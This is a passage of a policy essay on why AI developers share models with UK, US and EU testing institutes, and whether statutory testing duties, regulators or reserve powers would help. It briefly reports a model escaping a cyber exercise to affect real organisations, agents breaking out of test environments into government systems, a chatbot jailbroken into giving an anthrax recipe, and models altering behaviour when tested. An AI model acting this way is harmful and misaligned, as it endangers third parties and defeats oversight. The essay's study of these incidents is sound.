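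Google opposed SB 1047, but in 2025 it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, while warning that European rules could slow the technology down. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed too. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law, and the same year it set up political committees in the United States to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Glachant's model allows for a firm to spend on lobbying instead of cooperating, as Meta did.

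Anthropic and Meta fit a pattern in which companies that favour laws cooperate more readily. Anthropic favoured laws and cooperated early, while Meta opposed them and stayed off CAISI's list. The other companies don't fit it. Microsoft and xAI's owner asked for rules but joined late, and Google opposed a bill but was ahead of its rivals in cooperating in Britain. Six companies would be too few to establish a pattern even if they all fitted it, and companies take public positions on regulation partly to promote themselves.

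### Britain, Europe and the United States compared

The European Union has more legal power over AI developers than Britain but got access to Anthropic's Mythos models later, which suggests that legal power does not explain access. The EU's AI Act binds developers, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model. But in April AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, The New York Times reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

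The most likely reason is that AISI had more to offer than ENISA. It had about 100 staff and had built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States may also have helped, since AISI recruits from British intelligence agencies. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a formal demand from the Commission.

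A comparison between Britain and the United States, however, suggests that developers care about more than the quality of testing. AISI receives £66 million a year, about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. That is nearly nine times the roughly $10 million CAISI was due to receive in 2026. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, also rated AISI's overall capacity above CAISI's. Yet in September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations and withheld it from AISI.

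OpenAI made a different choice around the same time and let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. British law didn't require either company to allow testing, and both could use the same free testers, so neither factor can explain why they differed. Concern about safety can't easily explain it either, because Anthropic had the stronger reputation for it. But Anthropic had a different history with the US government, which had recently taken two of its models offline and reserved the right to do so again. British officials reportedly saw Anthropic's decision as falling into line with the Trump administration.

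Anthropic gave no reason, and a single withheld model may not reflect a policy. Later in September, however, the White House asked both companies to hold back models, and access returned only after the administration reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that American developers could then share models with AISI "without running afoul" of the administration. The wording suggests that developers had far more reason to care about their own government's reaction than about Britain's.

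### What companies did about earlier promises

A company's reasons for signing a pledge can differ from its reasons for keeping or neglecting it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

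The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83, then Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73 and Meta with 67. Apple, which signed last, scored 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the pledge may have mostly identified companies that were already careful, rather than changing how companies behaved.

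The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure fits their other results. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, three met two, and the remaining two can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17 per cent.

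Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, both for signing memoranda with the American institute. The score therefore reflects whether an agreement existed, not how many models a company sent or how long the evaluators had them. It may also leave out unannounced cooperation. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published themselves, so Google got no point, although Politico had reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind gave AISI some early access.

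At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish policies on severe risks by the following February. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained further signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The Midas Project, a campaign group, later found that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. In EIN Presswire's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), Jimmy Pham worried about companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through, which is behaviour the reputation explanation would predict.

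METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) applied a lower standard, listing companies that had published any frontier safety policy. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies that had promised a policy had published one. Meta and xAI had done so, but Mistral had not. Publishing a policy is a modest achievement, since critics complained that some policies let a company depart from them if its competitors took fewer precautions.

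The threat of law did little to prevent this. When the Seoul deadline passed, Labour was promising to pass a law within the year that would make the companies' commitments binding. A company that expected to be bound anyway had no reason to comply early except to gain practice.

### How much the evaluators see

AISI's researchers get no information about how companies train their most advanced models, according to The New York Times. This matters because a model that behaves well in a test might be safe, or might have been trained on similar tests. AISI is also studying whether models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and information about their training would help answer that. RUSI argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so unchanged access would leave them less able to evaluate newer models.

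Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that what kept her awake was how fast the technology was moving compared with the institutions that must respond to it, including governments. The short testing window that Maynard complained of in July may be one result of that speed. Since September, Leung has been AISI's vice-chair and has advised the government's AI taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

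Within those limits, developers have allowed some very intrusive tests. In its July tests without cyber safeguards, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published the results on 4 August, and in October Anthropic published its own analysis of why the model had behaved that way. AISI no longer leaves the internet on by default.

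After a government laboratory published embarrassing findings about its model, Anthropic investigated them in public. Fear of British legislation does not explain this well, because no bill was in prospect. Anthropic stood to benefit from learning why its model misbehaved, and silence would have hurt its reputation more. But the laboratory's tests took place some weeks after the model's release, and they led Anthropic to publish an analysis rather than withdraw the model.

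Evaluators have also found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. During the newspaper's visit, a chatbot gave the red team a recipe for anthrax after thousands of automated prompts. Davies says the companies try to repair such flaws. However, AISI keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot tell how many repairs worked.

Developers let the institutes attack their models but tell them little about training, and they keep the decision to release for themselves. These are roughly the limits one would expect if developers cooperate for their own benefit. Tests find faults that a company wants to know about, whereas training methods are its main trade secrets and a delayed launch costs it money. A weak threat of law would produce much the same limits, because a firm with little at stake makes only small concessions. The limits are evidence against a strong threat, which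 should have pushed at least one developer to concede more.

### Why nobody can yet rank the explanations

In these comparisons, free testing and access to government knowledge best explain routine cooperation, because companies gave AISI more access as its expertise grew, and gave it the most when no British law was near. Reputation is a good explanation for why companies sign public pledges and then keep them unevenly. Conviction helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic came first, and a desire to influence rules fits OpenAI's lobbying. Fear of Washington's existing powers is the best available explanation of what happened in September. Government sales seem a minor reason at most. The threat of new legislation may have helped in August 2024 and in the months after Labour's election, but it cannot account for the later British record on its own.

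Ranking these reasons by strength is much harder, mainly because too many changed at once. In the spring of 2026 Mythos showed that models had become better hackers, which made expert testers more useful, gave worried staff more cause for concern, drew public attention and led the White House to consider stricter rules. Three companies signed with CAISI in those weeks, as every explanation except government sales predicts. There are also about as many explanations as developers, so it is easy to find one that fits each company.

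The companies' own statements are weak evidence of why they cooperate. Microsoft spoke of trust, and the anonymous sources spoke of avoiding harsher measures. Both explanations could be true, but each is also what the speaker would have wanted the audience to hear.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts for *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They rated developers' likely compliance with security standards as high under a law, medium if it were a condition of federal contracts, medium-low under an industry certificate that relied on reputation, and low under voluntary collaboration. These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, and the high rating is for a law in force, not the threat of one.

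Events in 2027 may help distinguish between some of the explanations for why developers cooperate. Democratic control of Congress makes an American testing law more likely, while nothing similar is happening in Britain. If developers start giving CAISI longer testing periods or information about training, and AISI's access stays the same, the threat of legislation will look more important than it does now. Fear of export orders could produce the same result, though, so the comparison would work best while the Commerce Department is leaving developers alone. The institutes would also have to publish how many days they had with each model and what the developer withheld.

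## Would legal powers strengthen the institutes or cost them cooperation?

A law that turned the testers into inspectors could make developers more guarded if they share their models mainly because expert testing is useful to them. If they share models mainly to avoid something worse, the law could instead give the institutes' requests the backing they now lack. The effect also depends on what the law says, and its supporters want very different laws. Most of the detailed proposals for an institute's own powers are British, because American legislators have argued more about federal and state law than about what CAISI should become.

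### What a law could do

The most direct law would require developers to submit models for testing before release, as Warner's bill in the US Senate would. But evaluators would be entitled only to what the law listed. If the law gave them a model for 45 days but did not mention training methods, developers could still refuse to answer questions about training.

Parliament could instead establish AISI in law without giving it any power over companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper produced with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommends this and suggests the National Data Guardian as a model. The guardian, who advises on the use of patient data, is legally independent of the health department and issues guidance, but the Information Commissioner's Office is responsible for enforcement.

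Another possibility is a separate regulator, which Ritchie proposes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. It would enforce the promises that companies made at the Seoul summit, including testing before release, while AISI stayed a research body. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would instead have AISI do both jobs. Companies would need a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, to run a large data centre, or to build applications on a licensed model, and a board could order them to shut a model down. The data-centre licence would start at 10¹⁷ operations a second. A centre of that size would take about three years to reach the training threshold, so the scheme would cover many businesses that could never train a frontier model.

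With a reserve power, Parliament would pass a duty to submit models, but ministers could apply it only to a company that refused.

| Law | What AISI could compel | What becomes of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to submit models | Access, on the terms in the act | Replaced by a duty; kept only for requests that go beyond the act |
| Statutory institute with no enforcement role | Nothing | Kept, but partly spent if ministers present the act as the AI law they promised |
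| Separate regulator | Nothing, though the regulator could compel companies | Replaced by a duty |
| AISI as licensing authority | Access, and a halt to training or use | Replaced by a duty |
| Reserve power | Nothing until a developer refuses | Kept, and replaced by a duty only for a company that refuses |
| AI law that leaves testing out | Nothing | Spent |

The last row is the worst outcome for AISI. If ministers passed an act on copyright or deepfakes and called it the promised AI law, developers would conclude that Parliament would not legislate on AI again for some years.

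### The case for powers

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, with seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, bases its argument in *Guardrails for growth* mainly on accountability. It says the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide which AI risks society should accept and what safeguards it needs, decisions that companies make at present.

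The committee also makes an economic argument, citing estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. It argues that the country will get these benefits only if people trust the technology. Recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, have damaged that trust. The economic argument is the weaker one, because people have taken up AI quickly without a testing law, and a law might do little to reassure them.

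Legislation would be popular. Hansard records a peer telling the Lords in June 2026 that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches how AI and data affect society, had called the government's approach chronically insufficient and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". In a survey the institute published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, 72 per cent of people in Britain said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the previous survey. Ritchie cites later polls in which 89 per cent wanted an independent regulator and even the voters most hopeful about AI mostly wanted stronger laws. But support for regulation in general is a poor guide to whether people would accept losing a model they use every day.

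Ritchie's better argument is that voluntary testing may work only while companies find it easy to cooperate. AISI now gives them a useful free service, and its published evaluation of Mythos emphasised the model's new abilities as much as its risks. With a more dangerous model, cooperation might be harder. If AISI warned a company about a new risk, someone harmed by the model could use the warning in a negligence claim, so the company might prefer not to be told. A duty to submit models would remove that choice. No developer is known to have withheld a model from testing for this reason, and the interruption of September 2026 had other causes.

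A legal duty to test could still miss the models that matter most. One of the committee's ten gaps is weak controls on how companies use a model internally before releasing it. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the prime minister reading MPs a letter from AISI, which said that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. If testing were compulsory only before release, a developer could use an untested model to build its next one for months. A duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain would also not have covered Mythos 5.1, the best-known model withheld from AISI, because Anthropic had offered it only to American organisations.

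### The case for keeping AISI out of enforcement

The Tony Blair Institute opposes making AISI a regulator. It argues that developers and other governments respect AISI for its technical skill and work with it productively because it does not police them. It also thought in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to evaluate frontier models well enough to base legal decisions on the results. It therefore wanted AISI to concentrate on developing the methods instead of conducting every evaluation itself. Companies would remain responsible for the safety of their products, and the Tony Blair Institute suggested that they might best meet that responsibility through a market in outside testing.

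The Tony Blair Institute still supported legislation. It called making the companies' voluntary commitments binding a step in the right direction, and suggested that ministers might hold interim powers until the government could set up a regulator. It also wanted an act to protect AISI from ministers, and cited as a warning the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier advisory body that the government had meant to make independent but never did. In the Tony Blair Institute's view, this made the centre less effective.

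Part of the reasoning is now out of date. The Tony Blair Institute judged the risks from 2024's models too limited to justify a restrictive approach at that time. Models can now carry out attacks on company networks that would take a skilled person many hours. The concern about trust holds up better. A developer that gives AISI access to a model without safeguards, and to staff who can explain it, may provide only what the law requires if the same people can refuse it a licence. ControlAI's design has this weakness, although a developer that needed a licence could not refuse testing altogether.

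Ritchie takes the concern seriously and proposes keeping AISI and the regulator apart, with strict limits on what they can tell each other. AISI already keeps companies' secrets from the competition and communications regulators, and Ritchie notes that financial regulation solved a similar problem decades ago. However, a regulator that could learn nothing from AISI would need its own evaluators, and few people have the skills. If it could use everything AISI found, developers would be as cautious with AISI as with the regulator.

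British aviation offers a compromise. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash and publishes its conclusions, which the Civil Aviation Authority can use when it regulates airlines. The law restricts disclosure of what crews tell the investigators, so that crews will speak freely. An AI regulator could similarly receive AISI's conclusions about a model but not the conversations and working files behind them. Developers would still know that a bad conclusion could delay a launch, so this arrangement would do more to keep them candid than to keep them willing to give AISI access.

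### Would developers leave Britain?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued on the BBC on 6 December 2026 that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took a legal step of this kind, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin reports that Reynolds thought having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having players without rules. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he also thought Britain needs the newest models to deal with the security problems they create.

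The previous day Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Reynolds was objecting to Britain acting alone, and Metreweli did not have to say whether a British law should impose the requirement.

The European Union is the obvious test of his warning, because it has imposed binding duties on frontier developers since August 2025 and the leading American companies still sell there. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith uses the figures to show that regulation reduces access. But Britain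 has delays without an AI law, and the EU's rate is only four percentage points higher. The EU's data-protection and competition laws may explain some of the difference. However, the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so the figures probably don't show the full effect of the AI Act.

Britain's economy is less than a fifth the size of the EU's, so its market is easier for a developer to abandon. But the developer would still have to weigh the lost sales against the cost of the law. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that British sales of a model are worth 50 to a developer, that voluntary testing costs it 5, and that a legal duty to allow the same tests costs it 6 because of the paperwork. By leaving, the developer would save 6 and lose 50. Three American-owned companies already accept most of this burden voluntarily, so a duty that only matched current practice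 should not drive them out.

The calculation would change if British officials could hold up a release everywhere. If the expected cost of that was 60, leaving would be the better choice. A power to stop a model only in Britain lies between these cases. The developer would probably launch elsewhere and bring the model to Britain later, so British users and the people defending British computer systems would have to wait. Reynolds has a point that this delay could be a serious drawback when the model is good at finding security flaws. Ritchie replies that many of the worst risks favour the attacker, so having the model would not help defenders much, and that Britain can refuse an unsafe chatbot for children without America's agreement.

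The US government's position may matter more than the companies' accounts. A British legal duty might have helped the developers in September, because they could have told the White House that they had to give AISI their models. But an American official could have responded with an export order, which would have outweighed that duty. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It has the legal power to do so, but it cannot make a foreign company sell there.

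Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to Guardian reporting that Constantin cites. Developers could end that access and still sell their finished products to British customers, so this would require a smaller change in their position than the one Reynolds described.

Reynolds's argument also undermines any threat to legislate. If a law would make Britain lose access to the newest models, it would do so whether or not developers had been cooperating, so a minister who believes this has no more reason to legislate after a refusal than before one. In the simple model, both p and q fall towards zero. Any threat then comes from the companies, which don't need to make it because a cabinet minister has already described the risk on television.

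The officials' fear about AISI has a different effect, because it is a reason to avoid a law only while AISI has access to lose. If developers stopped sending models, that reason would disappear and a law would become more likely, as it should under a conditional threat. A minister who wanted to maintain the threat could say that Britain will not legislate as long as AISI keeps its access.

The government has not entirely abandoned the idea of a law. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing domestic protections before the international talks finish, while he seeks an agreement on AI safety through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. But a developer that had heard Reynolds would probably discount both statements.

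### When successful testing becomes a reason not to legislate

Some supporters of legislation fear that voluntary testing works well enough to weaken the case for a law. In May 2026, when an MP asked whether the government would change its cyber security bill to deal with vulnerabilities that AI had exposed, Narayan first praised AISI's work with the frontier companies, then said that ministers would keep the bill under review, according to Westminster Brief. He gave much the same answer in July about powers to compel testing.

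The shadow of hierarchy predicts that cooperation will forestall legislation in this way, and a government that legislated despite being impressed by that cooperation would be breaking its side of the bargain. The public may still get a poor deal, because early access addresses only one of the committee's ten gaps. It does not protect employees who speak out, compensate people harmed by a model, control what a company does with a model before release, or require anyone to report incidents. When ministers cite AISI's access as a reason not to have an AI law, they credit developers with solving problems that testing does not address.

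The Joint Committee on Human Rights also identified problems that AISI could not solve even by testing every model before release. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee complains that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and that no single body coordinates regulation.

It is less certain how much successful testing has held back a British law. If it were the main obstacle, the failure in September should have brought a bill closer, and it did not. In a written statement to MPs on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan said that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to manage the risks, but he proposed no duty to submit models. In December Reynolds opposed such a duty because Britain depends on foreign technology, a reason that would hold even if AISI had never tested anything.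 Successful testing has given ministers a convenient answer to questions in Parliament, but they seem to have had other reasons for not legislating.

In May 2024 a Commons committee proposed a partial remedy. It asked the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing, according to Wired-Gov, which republishes official announcements. Naming needs no legislation, and it would stop ministers from describing access in general terms when some companies had not submitted their models.

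### Reserve powers in medicine and the press

A reserve power could fix the weakness in Narayan's conditional remarks, because ministers would not need to find time for a bill after a refusal. They could also use it against a single company, which would avoid free riding. In the earlier British example, developers saw a 5 per cent chance of a law if they refused and 1 per cent if they cooperated, so a law costing 100 gave them a stake of 4. Suppose a reserve power would cost the targeted company only 30, but the chance of its use was 50 per cent after a refusal and 2 per cent otherwise. The stake would be 0.48 × 30 = 14.4, nearly three times the cost of cooperating.

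Britain has used such a power for decades to control what the National Health Service pays for branded medicines. Drug companies can join a voluntary scheme that the government negotiates with their trade association, under which they pay back part of their sales revenue when spending on these medicines grows too fast. Parliament created a statutory alternative in the Health Act 1999, whose provisions are now in the National Health Service Act 2006. Ministers can limit prices and demand payments from companies outside the voluntary scheme, but generally not from a member for the medicines the scheme covers. They can expel a member, after giving it a chance to respond, if its conduct shows the scheme is not working in its case.

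The 2006 Act therefore contains both the threat and the assurance, which a minister's speech cannot reliably provide. Two American firms, AbbVie and Eli Lilly, tested it in January 2023 by leaving the voluntary scheme after its payment rate rose to 26.5 per cent of sales. They came under the statutory scheme instead and went on selling in Britain, but gained little by leaving because the government raised the statutory rate that year as well.

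The comparison with AI is limited because the health service buys most of the medicines sold in Britain, and no British customer matters nearly as much to an AI developer. A payment is also easy to measure, unlike the quality of access to a model. The power also did not protect Britain from American pressure. In a trade deal with the Trump administration in December 2025, the government agreed to cap the voluntary scheme's rate for newer medicines at 15 per cent.

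Press regulation shows how such a power can fail. After an inquiry into phone hacking by journalists, Parliament passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Under it, a newspaper that stayed outside an officially recognised regulator could have had to pay its opponent's legal costs even if it won. The threat was conditional and aimed at each publisher separately, but a minister had to bring the section into force. No minister did, the large newspapers stayed outside the recognised regulator, and Parliament repealed the section in 2024.

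A trigger clause avoids this problem by making a duty take effect automatically when a stated event occurs. For AI, the event might be a developer putting a new model on sale in Britain without first giving AISI at least 30 days with it. Release dates are public and AISI could certify the 30 days, so there would be little to dispute. But the clause would apply whatever the reason for a refusal, so in September it could have imposed a duty on companies for doing what the White House had asked. A sensible compromise would let ministers suspend the duty if they gave Parliament their reasons. Having to give reasons would make inaction more embarrassing than it was with section 40.

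Some emergency powers would not help AISI. In September, peers called for ministers to be able to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). Ministers could use this power against a dangerous system whatever its developer's record with AISI, so it gives a company little extra reason to send AISI its models.

The government has come close to proposing a reserve power. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith reads the clause much more broadly, as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models and punish those that do not comply.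 A developer could fall within the clause's scope if, for example, an energy company or a data centre used its model.

Smith objects that Parliament had only about a week to consider the clause. The clause is also hard to reconcile with Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law. It does not serve as a reserve power for AISI, because Smith does not describe inspection as depending on a refusal to cooperate. A developer that had sent AISI every model could face the same inspection as one that had sent none.

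Ministers plan to consult industry and set the details in secondary legislation, so they could still add the missing condition. For example, they could exempt a developer from routine inspection for as long as AISI confirmed that it had received each new model on time. Companies would then have a reason to keep sending models, but AISI would be deciding who escaped inspection, which would bring it closer to being the regulator that the Tony Blair Institute did not want it to become.
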